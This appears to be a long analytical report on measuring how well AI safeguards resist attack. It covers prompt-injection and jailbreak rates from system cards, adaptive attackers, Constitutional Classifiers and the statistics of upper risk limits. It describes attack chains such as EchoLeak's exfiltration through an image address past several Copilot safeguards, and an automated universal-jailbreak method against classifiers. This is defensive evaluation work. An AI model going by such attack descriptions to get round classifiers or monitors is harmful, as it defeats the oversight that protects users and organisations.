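| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.6, 3.7 or 3.8 Flash | 150 | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 34% |

The attacks in this test only had to make the model take an unrelated, usually harmless action, and a model might resist harmful instructions more often. The test also ran with Google's separate filters switched off. In a smaller comparison with those filters on, a weaker attacker with 25 queries succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios. Stronger attackers with more attempts and no filters to get past had succeeded against the same model in nearly all of the 100 scenarios. The filters may explain some of that difference, but so may the differences in attackers, number of attempts and scenarios.

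### A success rate needs a description of the attacker

The supplier of a product built on Gemini 4 Argon could truthfully report an attack success rate of 0%, 13% or 34% for the same defending model, depending on which row of that table it chose. A standard that requires "a success rate below 1%" without specifying the attacker would mostly test the supplier's choice of attacker.

The description of the attacker can be short. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) specifies an attacker who knows the defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules but not its internal parameters. The attacker gets up to ten rounds of queries and can't reuse what they learn on one page when attacking the next. That last condition is easy to overlook but may matter a great deal, because real attackers remember what worked. In one of Kurakin and colleagues' experiments,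 Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attacks in 35% of scenarios when the attacker started afresh each time, but in only 5% when they could carry over what had worked before.

A standard could set a minimum attacker in this way, much as the Common Criteria do with attack potential. Keeping the minimum up to date would be harder. Gemini 4 Argon looked unbreakable at 150 attempts until the researchers used a stronger model to attack it, so a result obtained with last year's attacker may be a poor measure of this year's risk. Laboratories also can't simply borrow the best attack tools, because most researchers withhold them for fear of misuse. The one openly available adaptive attack that Kurakin and colleagues could reproduce succeeded in only 2 of 80 scenarios, so most products would pass if a standard named that tool.

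Even when a good attacker fails, the defence may still be breakable. As Nasr and colleagues put it, a test can only fail to show that a defence is broken. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a new training defence, reports an adaptive attack that failed because the attacking program never received a useful signal to learn from. The paper does not count this failure as evidence of robustness and limits its claim to static attacks. A supplier of an email assistant could limit its claims in the same way, so that the head of IT would know that nobody had yet shown how the product holds up against an attacker who adapts to it.

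## How well do the safeguards of deployed systems hold?

Large developers now publish attack results for the models used in products like the email assistant, usually in a system card, a document that describes the tests of a new model. In some of the newest tests, only about one in 500 prompt injection attempts succeeds. An attacker who can keep trying is much more likely to succeed, and testers with enough time and access still find jailbreaks.

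### Prompt injection in the newest models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports two quite different results for attacks that hide instructions in outside content. In OpenAI's internal test with an automated attacker, the model resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%, so the share that succeeded fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

The second result comes from Gray Swan, a company that runs hacking contests and builds automated attack tools. It tested Astra on 1,810 attacks collected from its contests, covering coding, computer use and other tools. Averaged over the scenarios, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% is not directly comparable with the 0.21%, which is a rate for single attempts and comes from a different set of attacks.

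Anthropic reports similar results for its own models. According to the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, the model did as well as Claude Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test reported. Anthropic adds that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. For Opus 5, released in July, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes attack success rates of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The 15-attempt rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

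Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are not directly comparable, although both tests used Gray Swan's attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0% in OpenAI's test and 20.0% in Anthropic's, so OpenAI's was probably harder. Anthropic's test had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator.

A more serious limitation is that the benchmark is mostly static. It allows 15 attempts, but contestants wrote the attacks to beat earlier systems, so it can't measure how well Opus 5 or Astra would resist an attacker who adapts to them, like the one Kurakin and colleagues used against Gemini 4 Argon.

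The email assistant may not run on a flagship model, since a supplier whose product reads thousands of emails a day has good reason to choose a cheaper one. Cheaper models seem to be improving too. In October, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported such an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5. The head of IT should still ask for the results of the model she is buying, since a supplier could easily quote those of a more expensive model in the same family.

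### What happens when attackers retry

Anthropic has published success rates for repeated attempts for several models, and OpenAI now does so for Gray Swan's test. The table lists the newest models first.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra, 1,810 Gray Swan attacks | – | 8.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, 1,130 Gray Swan attacks | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
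| Claude Opus 4.8, same attacks | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, safeguards off | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, safeguards on | – | 57.1% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding tasks, safeguards off | 0% | 0% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |

In the Opus 4.6 results, which VentureBeat took from Anthropic's system card of February 2026, every attack failed in a restricted coding environment, but attacks succeeded in most cases when the model operated a computer through a graphical interface. The email assistant doesn't closely resemble either setting, so its supplier can't use either number as an estimate for it. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reports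 attack success rates as high as 92% for some competing models.

Developers usually add further safeguards around the model, such as classifiers, but how much these help varies a good deal. For Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface, they cut the attack success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. For Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, a system that visits web pages and clicks on things for the user, they cut the success rate per attempt from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to another VentureBeat article on Anthropic's results. The difference may come partly from improved safeguards and partly from measuring success within 200 attempts in one test and per attempt in the other.

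The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0% of 129 browser scenarios, but the "may" in the title is necessary. An adaptive attacker succeeded 1% of the time against an earlier Anthropic browser agent, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes even that rate as a meaningful risk. A low rate still matters because a browser agent visits many web pages, and anyone can write a web page.

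### Jailbreaks, with and without the outer safeguards

OpenAI's card is more detailed on jailbreaks. Automated attackers wrote a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and hacking, and OpenAI measured how often each model refused to help. It switched off the classifiers that normally surround the model. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol refused | GPT-6 Astra refused | GPT-6 Luna refused |
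| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% (3.6–8.1) | 97.3% (95.6–98.7) | 73.8% (69.1–77.9) |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% (7.4–13.5) | 98.2% (96.8–99.5) | 73.0% (68.3–77.2) |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% (17.6–25.7) | 94.7% (92.5–96.8) | 77.0% (72.5–81.0) |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% (43.2–53.3) | 98.3% (96.9–99.5) | 89.3% (85.7–92.0) |
| Hacking | 59.0% (53.9–64.1) | 91.5% (88.4–94.4) | 87.5% (83.8–90.5) |

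The comparison favors the new models, because the attackers built the prompts to defeat older ones. OpenAI acknowledges this, and took half the prompts from an attacker that it had not used in Astra's training. Luna, the fastest and cheapest of the three models, let through roughly a quarter of the biology attacks, although it belongs to the same family as Astra. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing too much in general.

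OpenAI also ran a test in which attackers changed their approach over several turns of a conversation. When attackers had *n* attempts, the model passed only if all *n* failed. This standard is strict but sensible, since an attacker needs only one set of instructions for a dangerous experiment. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

An outside test with safeguards on gave a more modest result. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, sent Astra requests that it thought a model should refuse. Astra refused 82.9% of them, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. SecureBio and OpenAI may disagree about which requests are harmful, and an answer that SecureBio counts as a failure isn't necessarily dangerous. Even so, the head of IT could not have guessed either of Astra's refusal rates from those in OpenAI's table.

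Before the release, four private companies looked for jailbreaks that defeated OpenAI's policies without making the model much less capable. They had more access than ordinary users, including feedback on which safeguard had blocked them, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws), and OpenAI added countermeasures. One part of this automated search used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips. The attackers could also read the model's reasoning and OpenAI's internal policies, which made their work easier. OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks, which work across many prohibited requests, exist for any model of this kind, and says it aims to make them expensive to find.

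### A system-prompt rule that helps

OpenAI's card also contains some of the better evidence for rules written in plain English. OpenAI gave models ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions in simulated workplaces with email, sales software and similar tools, then counted harmful outcomes. It ran the test with and without a written policy telling the model when to ask the user for approval.

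With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate of harmful outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. The policy made less difference to Astra, whose overall rate fell from 3.4% to 3.0% and whose rate of leaking data was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. Anthropic similarly found that safety instructions in the system prompt of its own chat service made Opus 5 handle harmful requests better.

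These results are consistent with the poor performance of system-prompt rules under adaptive attack, because OpenAI's scenarios were difficult but didn't include an attacker who reworded an email until the rule stopped working. A rule about confidential files is probably worth having in the email assistant because it prevents mistakes, but a determined stranger may still get the files.

### Constitutional Classifiers

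Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented classifiers in commercial use. They protect against jailbreaks, mainly those used to get help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic built them.

The developers first wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is and isn't allowed. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model then generated many example requests and answers for each category. The developers had these rewritten in other languages and in the style of known jailbreaks, added harmless examples to reduce false alarms, and trained two classifiers on the result. One classifier checks the user's input, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it before it is finished. When the developers learn of a new danger,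 they can add it to the constitution and generate new training data.

Anthropic offered a bounty of up to $15,000 to anyone who could use a single jailbreak to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions from a prototype. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was too expensive to run for Anthropic to sell it as a product.

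The next version was more practical. In a test with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% when the classifiers were added. Refusals in normal traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computation required rose by 23.7%. Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public for a week in February 2025. About 339 people took part, in more than 300,000 chats. Four of them passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

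The 4.4% figure, the failure of 183 people and the success of four are all results for closely related safeguards. The bounty is the most informative because participants were trying to beat that particular system and could win money. But such a result guarantees little, since the public demonstration, a similar challenge with more people, ended in a universal jailbreak within a week.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version whose classifier reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it, which makes a harmful answer harder to disguise. A first check, which needs little computation, runs on every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. The first check uses the model's internal activations, which are numbers the model already computes as it writes. This arrangement used about a fortieth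 of the computation needed to run the second classifier on every conversation, and it refused 0.05% of normal traffic. In 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one high-risk weakness.

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for Astra, with fast classifiers that pass suspicious content to a slower model for a decision. In some higher-risk uses, it also pauses the answer while the slower model checks it.

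### Where to set the threshold, and how to check a classifier

Anthropic has changed its safety margin more than once. The blogger thezvi noted in *Claude Opus 5*, a review of that model's card, that safety classifiers triggered on 5% of one benchmark, down from 42%, with little change in measured robustness. Two months later, Anthropic chose what it calls a temporarily wider margin for Opus 5.5 while it works to reduce false alarms. It reported no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak for that model, but that finding may not hold if Anthropic later narrows the margin. A residual-risk figure therefore needs to include the classifier's margin setting as well as its version.

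A false alarm also does less harm if the product has a useful fallback. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers pass flagged requests to the less capable Opus 4.8 instead of refusing them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next release, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes a single model sold in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. The blogger thezvi reports the same arrangement for their successors in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Buyers of the general version of these products depend on the classifiers to withhold abilities that the underlying model has.

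Anthropic also has a newer monitor, which asks the model to judge each conversation just after answering. On Fable 5, the monitor found 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. These percentages measure agreement between two detectors, so a jailbreak that both miss doesn't lower them. The monitor doesn't block anything, and even a correct flag comes after the user has the answer.

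### The UK AI Security Institute's measurements

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the safeguards of several developers and measured how long an expert needs to defeat them, which system cards usually leave out. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But between two models released six months apart, the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours.

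This is real progress, but a success rate alone would not show it, because AISI eventually broke both models. Under the Common Criteria, the improvement would not change the score either. Ten minutes and seven hours both count as less than a day, which earns 0 points. Needing an expert adds 6 points and needing restricted information might add 3, for a total of 9, so both models would fail at every level of vulnerability analysis. The scale was written with products such as smartcards in mind, and a finer scale for short attacks would suit language models better.

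AISI's researchers have since automated part of the work. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first fully automated attack to produce universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack also defeated the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5. Its only feedback from the classifiers was whether they had flagged each attempt.

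The attack triggers many flags before it succeeds, so the researchers recommend that developers look for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one separately. OpenAI already escalates accounts that reach certain risk thresholds and can restrict or ban them. A supplier that relies on this kind of monitoring should include it in its security claim, since the classifier is weaker without it. The supplier should also say what happens when an attacker spreads the attempts over many accounts.

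### Public contests

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which participants sent 1.8 million prompt-injection attacks to 22 agents in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 of the attacks, about 3.3%, made an agent break its rules, for instance by revealing private data or carrying out a forbidden payment. When the researchers turned the best attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models, nearly all of the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks often worked on more than one model, and larger or more capable models weren't much safer.

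*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a successor to this contest. The new contest was closer to the email assistant's situation because participants had to hide their instructions in outside content, and the agent's final answer had to show the user no sign of the attack. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. At least one attack worked against every model, and success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

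The two overall rates, which are nearly the same, provide little evidence about whether agents became safer between the contests. The tasks, models and participants all changed, and people in contests tend to send many variations of an attack once it works. The 17-fold difference between the best and worst models in the second contest is more useful because it suggests that a supplier's choice of model matters a great deal.

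Benchmarks drawn from contests also become less useful as models improve. According to TechFeed, Anthropic replaced the benchmark from the first contest because its models had nearly saturated it. OpenAI has retired two of its older prompt-injection tests because recent models did too well on them.

### EchoLeak

In June 2025, Microsoft published a record of a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails, documents and chats. Researchers at Aim Security had found the flaw and named it EchoLeak. No attacker is known to have used it against a real customer, but EchoLeak is still the best public example of how several safeguards in a widely used product can fail together. Copilot is also very similar to the email assistant.

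An outsider could exploit the flaw by sending an employee a single email. If the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, the retriever would add the email to the model's input along with internal documents. The model would follow the email's instructions and put confidential information into a web address in its answer. The employee's software would then contact that address to load an image, sending the information to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

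*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that bypassed several safeguards in turn. The first was a classifier meant to keep emails containing malicious instructions away from the model. Copilot also had code that removed outside links from its answers but missed some forms of link. Finally, a rule limited which websites the page could contact, but it allowed a Microsoft service that could forward requests to outside servers.

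The last two safeguards were deterministic controls, and they also failed, but in a different way. Each had a specific gap between the rule the developers wanted and the rule the code enforced. Once Microsoft knew about the gaps, its engineers could close them. They could also retrain the classifier to catch the researchers' email, but they would still not know how many other emails would get through.

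EchoLeak also shows a gap in the argument for the email assistant's permission check. The check covers only outgoing email, but in EchoLeak the information left when the software displayed an answer, so the file would have leaked even if the check had worked perfectly. The company's claim that no confidential file leaves because of a stranger's email would have to cover every route out of the product, including images and links.

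Microsoft recorded the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public CVE catalogue, where suppliers and researchers list security flaws. Microsoft classed the flaw as a form of command injection that could disclose information, and rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. It fixed the service on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

The record worked well for announcing and repairing one attack, but it could mislead as a description of residual risk. A customer who sees that CVE-2025-32711 is fixed may conclude that strangers' emails can no longer manipulate Copilot. Microsoft has closed one chain of weaknesses, but the model still processes instructions and data as a single text. The catalogue has no obvious place for this remaining weakness, which has no first or last affected version.

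### What the reports disclose

OpenAI often reports the share of attacks that a model resists, while Anthropic reports the share that succeed. Reporting resistance can make a large change look small. In OpenAI's card of April 2026, resistance fell from 99.8% for GPT-5.4 to 96.3% for GPT-5.5, which means that the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, or about 18 times as many. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, complained that OpenAI didn't describe what the test measured, and VentureBeat pointed out that the test covered only known attacks on one part of the product. The card for Astra is a clear improvement, since it includes an outside benchmark, a stated number of attempts and confidence intervals for the jailbreak tests.

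The head of IT could not calculate the risk of her own assistant from any of these documents, because the developers tested models and their own products, while her supplier has added a system prompt, a retriever, a classifier and a set of tools. The supplier could still copy the better parts of the documents' formats.

| Source | Discloses | Leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Jailbreak refusals with confidence intervals, safeguards off; injection success within 15 attempts; part of the computing effort | How many new jailbreaks its own testers found, and how much effort each took |
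| Anthropic's Gray Swan results for Opus 5, as quoted by Schneier | Success within 1 and 15 attempts, with other developers' models for comparison | Attacks written specifically to beat Opus 5 |
| Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6, as reported by VentureBeat | Success by setting, number of attempts and safeguards on or off | The effect of safeguards that a customer adds |
| Anthropic's conversation monitor, as reported by Business Today | Agreement with a more expensive classifier; false positives | Harmful conversations that both detectors miss |
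| Sharma and colleagues, Constitutional Classifiers | Training method, bounty results, false refusals, computing cost | Prompt injection, which these classifiers weren't built to stop |
| AISI, *Frontier AI Trends Report* | Expert time needed for a universal jailbreak | The names of the models compared |
| Zou and colleagues; Dziemian and colleagues | Numbers of attempts, successes, models and scenarios | Whether a particular product's own filters would have stopped the attacks |
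| Microsoft's record of EchoLeak | Product, type of flaw, severity, state of repair | How often the classifier misses other hostile emails |

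## Can test results put an upper limit on the risk?

A test can support a claim such as "fewer than 1% of hostile emails will make the assistant leak a file", as long as the test emails resemble those the company will receive. This upper limit is simple to calculate, and a supplier could report it next to any attack success rate. Ensuring that the test emails are representative is much harder, because attackers choose what they send.

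### What a clean test shows

Suppose the supplier sends 300 hostile emails through the whole assistant and none of them causes a leak. The measured rate is 0%, but the supplier may have been lucky. If each email independently has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For *p* = 1% this is about 4.9%, and for any higher *p* it is lower. The supplier can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no more than about 1%. "95% confidence" means that testers who set their limits this way would set them too low at most 5% of the time.

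For *n* trials without a success, the upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. It shows how quickly the cost of testing rises:

| Rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Trials needed without a single success |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

If some attacks succeed, the tester needs the exact binomial limit, also called the Clopper–Pearson limit. For *k* successes in *n* trials, it is the value of *p* at which a tester would see *k* or fewer successes exactly 5% of the time:

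Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from *i* = 0 to *k*

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* trials out of *n*. One success in 300 trials gives an upper limit of 1.6%. Three successes give 2.6%, although the measured rate is 1%.

These limits are too low if the trials are not independent. Suppose the 300 emails are 30 variations on each of ten ideas, and the variations on an idea always succeed or fail together. The supplier has then, in effect, run only ten trials, so the upper limit is 26%.

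These upper limits are also too low if the supplier picks the best of several results. If ten versions of a classifier each miss 1% of attacks and their errors are unrelated, there is a 40% chance that at least one version will catch all 300 attacks in a test. A supplier that ships this version and reports only its result has not ruled out a miss rate above 1%. The supplier should test the chosen version again on new attacks or use a stricter confidence level for each version.

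### The attacks in the collection and the attacks outside it

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in February 2026, gives statistical guidance to evaluators who use benchmarks, or fixed sets of questions. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary, evaluators often confuse a model's accuracy on the questions in the benchmark (benchmark accuracy) with its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions (generalized accuracy). Confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also have to account for the choice of questions.

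The same distinction applies to missed attacks. If a classifier always gives the same email the same score, one run on 300 emails gives its exact missed-attack rate for those emails. The supplier needs a confidence limit only to make claims about other emails, which are what the head of IT cares about.

NIST asks evaluators to choose a statistical model explicitly and disclose its assumptions. For an attack test, the main assumption is that future attacks come from the same population as the tested ones. The guidance's examples are general knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, where a similar assumption is fairly reasonable because nobody writes next year's questions to defeat one particular model. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a second NIST document, still a draft in March, as a set of voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running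 them and reporting the results.

The upper limit assumes that real attacks will resemble the tested ones, and an adaptive attacker breaks that assumption. No fixed attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro when it was protected by PIGuard, one of the filters that Nasr and colleagues tested. If those attacks covered the same 80 scenarios as the adaptive search, the 95% upper limit on the success rate was 3.7%. The adaptive search then succeeded in 71% of scenarios. The limit was calculated correctly, and testing ten times as many fixed attacks without a success would only have lowered it further from 71%.

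A tester can still calculate a valid limit for adaptive attacks by fixing the attacker in advance. For example, a laboratory could draw 100 scenarios at random and give the same attack program 150 attempts at each. If the program never succeeds, the laboratory can be 95% confident that it would succeed within 150 attempts in no more than about 3% of such scenarios. The result doesn't cover a stronger attacker, such as the one that ended Gemini 4 Argon's clean record at 150 attempts.

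### Repeated attempts

If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A supplier that reports a 1% success rate usually means an average over many scenarios, though, and the same average can hide very different risks:

| How the scenarios differ | Success rate for one attempt | Scenarios in which an attacker succeeds within 100 attempts |
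| --- | --- | --- |
| *p* = 1% in every scenario | 1% | 63% |
| *p* = 10% in one scenario in ten, 0 in the rest | 1% | 10% |
| *p* = 100% in one scenario in a hundred, 0 in the rest | 1% | 1% |

The last row describes a product with one badly protected function. Retrying doesn't help an attacker there, but anyone who finds that function succeeds at once.

When attack success rates differ between scenarios, putting the average into the formula overstates the effect of retrying. From Anthropic's 4.7% success rate for a single attempt on Claude Opus 4.5, the formula gives 99% within 100 attempts, but the measured rate was 63%. The formula can also give too low a figure, because it doesn't account for attackers who learn from each failure.

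The opposite error occurs if a tester estimates *p* separately for each scenario, applies the formula to each estimate and averages the results. A scenario with no successes in 100 attempts gets an estimated *p* of 0, so the formula predicts that no attempt will ever succeed, although the true *p* may be 0.5%.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, measured this error and proposed a correction. They assume that the values of *p* follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit its shape to the test results. From the share of scenarios broken within *n* attempts, they then predict the share broken within a larger number *N*:

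share broken within *N* ≈ 1 − (1 − share broken within *n*) × (*n*/*N*)^α

The fitted number α describes how many scenarios have a very small *p*. For instance, if attackers break 60% of scenarios within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 84%. (A larger α means that the remaining scenarios fall faster. The paper's discussion of attack budgets puts this the wrong way round, but its formulas are right.)

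The researchers tested the method on 159 harmful requests, using three jailbreak methods, two models and two programs that judged whether an answer was harmful. Its predictions for 1,000 attempts, based on results from 100, were wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average. The scenario-by-scenario formula was wrong by 12.04 points and never overestimated. Rankings also changed with the number of attempts allowed. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random changes to spelling and capital letters worked less often on the first attempt than a trained attack model, but by 15 attempts they had succeeded on more of the requests.

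Suppliers should be careful about using this method for a well-protected product, because the test doesn't show how well it predicts when successes are rare. In all 12 combinations, attackers had succeeded on between 72% and 100% of the requests within 1,000 attempts. Feng and colleagues also assume that attempts are independent. Changing the judge sometimes changed the result by more than the prediction error. With spelling changes against Llama 3.1, the true figure was 98% under one judge and 88% under the other.

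NIST's guidance recommends another way to handle differences between scenarios: generalized linear mixed models, which separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In NIST's example, models scored about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks but answered repeated questions more consistently on one of them. In an attack test, high consistency would mean that retrying the same attack adds little to its chance of success.

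### Two filters

The chance that an attack gets past two filters is

(share that the first filter misses) × (share of those that the second filter also misses)

Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same attacks.

A supplier can measure the joint miss rate of two filters by testing them together. Suppose each filter alone misses 10% of hostile emails. Of 1,000 hostile emails, 100 get past the first filter, and 60 of those also get past the second. The joint miss rate is 6%, six times the 1% the supplier would get by multiplying the two separate rates. An adaptive attacker raises the rate further, because he keeps only the emails that get past both filters.

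False alarms also add up when filters are combined. If each filter blocks 5% of harmless emails and the assistant rejects anything that either filter flags, staff lose between 5% and 10% of their harmless mail. A supplier that advertises a combined missed-attack rate should also report the combined false-alarm rate.

### Certified missed-attack rates

Some researchers now build the confidence limit into the design of the safeguard. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, use an ordinary language model as a filter. Its system prompt tells it to answer BLOCK or ALLOW, and the researchers search for a prompt whose missed-attack rate they can certify. Their simpler method works as follows:

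1. The developer chooses a maximum missed-attack rate, such as 10%, and a confidence level, here 90%.
2. A program writes 20 candidate prompts, using training examples only.
3. The developer runs every candidate on a separate set of attacks and calculates the exact binomial limit for each. Because there are 20 candidates, each gets only a twentieth of the permitted 10% chance of error, so the confidence level for a single prompt is 99.5%.
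4. The developer discards every prompt whose limit is above the maximum, and keeps the remaining prompt that lets through the most harmless text.

Step 3 deals with picking the best of several results, but it requires a prompt's measured miss rate to be lower than the rate being certified. To certify a miss rate of at most 10%, a prompt may miss at most five of 149 attacks in the certification set (3.4%), or about 67 of 903 (7.4%). In four of 12 prompt-injection settings, the simpler method found no prompt that it could certify. A second method, which rewrites prompts in response to the results while restricting how much it learns from the certification set, found one in all 12.

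The certificates held for new examples from the same collections. The researchers split one collection at random 50 times and repeated the second method each time, and every certified prompt stayed within its target on the held-out attacks.

But the targets are 10%, 20% and 30%, which are high for an assistant that can send files. A filter set to a strict target also blocks a lot of harmless text. With GPT-5.4 mini as the judge and a 10% target, the selected prompt missed 1% of attacks hidden in documents but blocked 22% of harmless documents. At that rate, an employee who receives 60 harmless emails a day would have about 13 of them blocked. With a 30% target, the filter missed 18% of attacks and blocked 11% of harmless documents.

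Jawad and colleagues state that the certificate doesn't cover adaptive attackers or a change in the mix of attacks. They did test one prompt, certified at 10%, against attackers who could send up to 100 variations of each attack, and at most 7% of the attacks got through. This is encouraging, but they used only 30 attacks, and two successes in 30 are compatible with a true rate of almost 20%. The attackers also sent variations from a prepared list and didn't learn from the replies. Another weakness is that the code lets text through when it can't interpret the judge's answer. A supplier should block the text in that case, since otherwise an attacker only has to make the judge produce such an answer.

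A standard could adopt this certificate's form with little change. The certificate would include a maximum rate, a confidence level, a named collection and an allowance for the number of versions tried. It would lapse when the supplier changes the underlying model.

### Forecasting rare failures

A popular assistant may process billions of requests, so failures that no test would find can still happen every day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict them from a small test. Instead of recording whether a request produced a harmful answer, they measure the probability that it would, even when this probability is tiny. If *n* requests have the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

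1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

A few requests with unusually high failure probabilities usually account for much of the risk, so the researchers look at the ten highest probabilities in the test instead of using one average for all requests. They fit a straight line to these on a suitable logarithmic scale and extend it to estimate the highest probability among, say, 100 times as many requests.

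The researchers forecast misuse in 90,000 requests from a test of 900, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is accurate enough to tell a negligible risk from a serious one, but when the forecast is 1 in 1,000, the true risk could still be 1 in 100. Across their tests of the worst single request, the forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

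Newer work estimates the risk for one request at a time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports estimating probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Ordinary sampling would probably produce no harmful answers in 500 tries. The researchers instead use importance sampling, which means they sample from an unsafe version of the model that often gives harmful answers, then correct for the difference. If the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the real model, that answer is counted as a thousandth of a harmful answer. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also uses importance sampling. It argues that with a billion users even a one-in-a-billion failure matters, and that developers need such estimates to decide whether the residual risk is tolerable.

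*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses no second model. It samples from the original model and repeatedly shifts effort towards unfinished answers that look likely to turn harmful.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) warn in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that existing estimators of this kind can be systematically biased or collapse to an estimate of zero. A supplier might easily mistake that zero for evidence that the risk is low. The rule of three is crude, but it never gives an upper limit of zero.

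One-request methods could measure the random part of the email assistant's risk, which is how often the model obeys a given hostile email despite the rule in its system prompt. The supplier can't use them to predict which email a stranger will write next. Jones and colleagues cover many requests, but they assume that attackers don't adapt and that the test set resembles later use.

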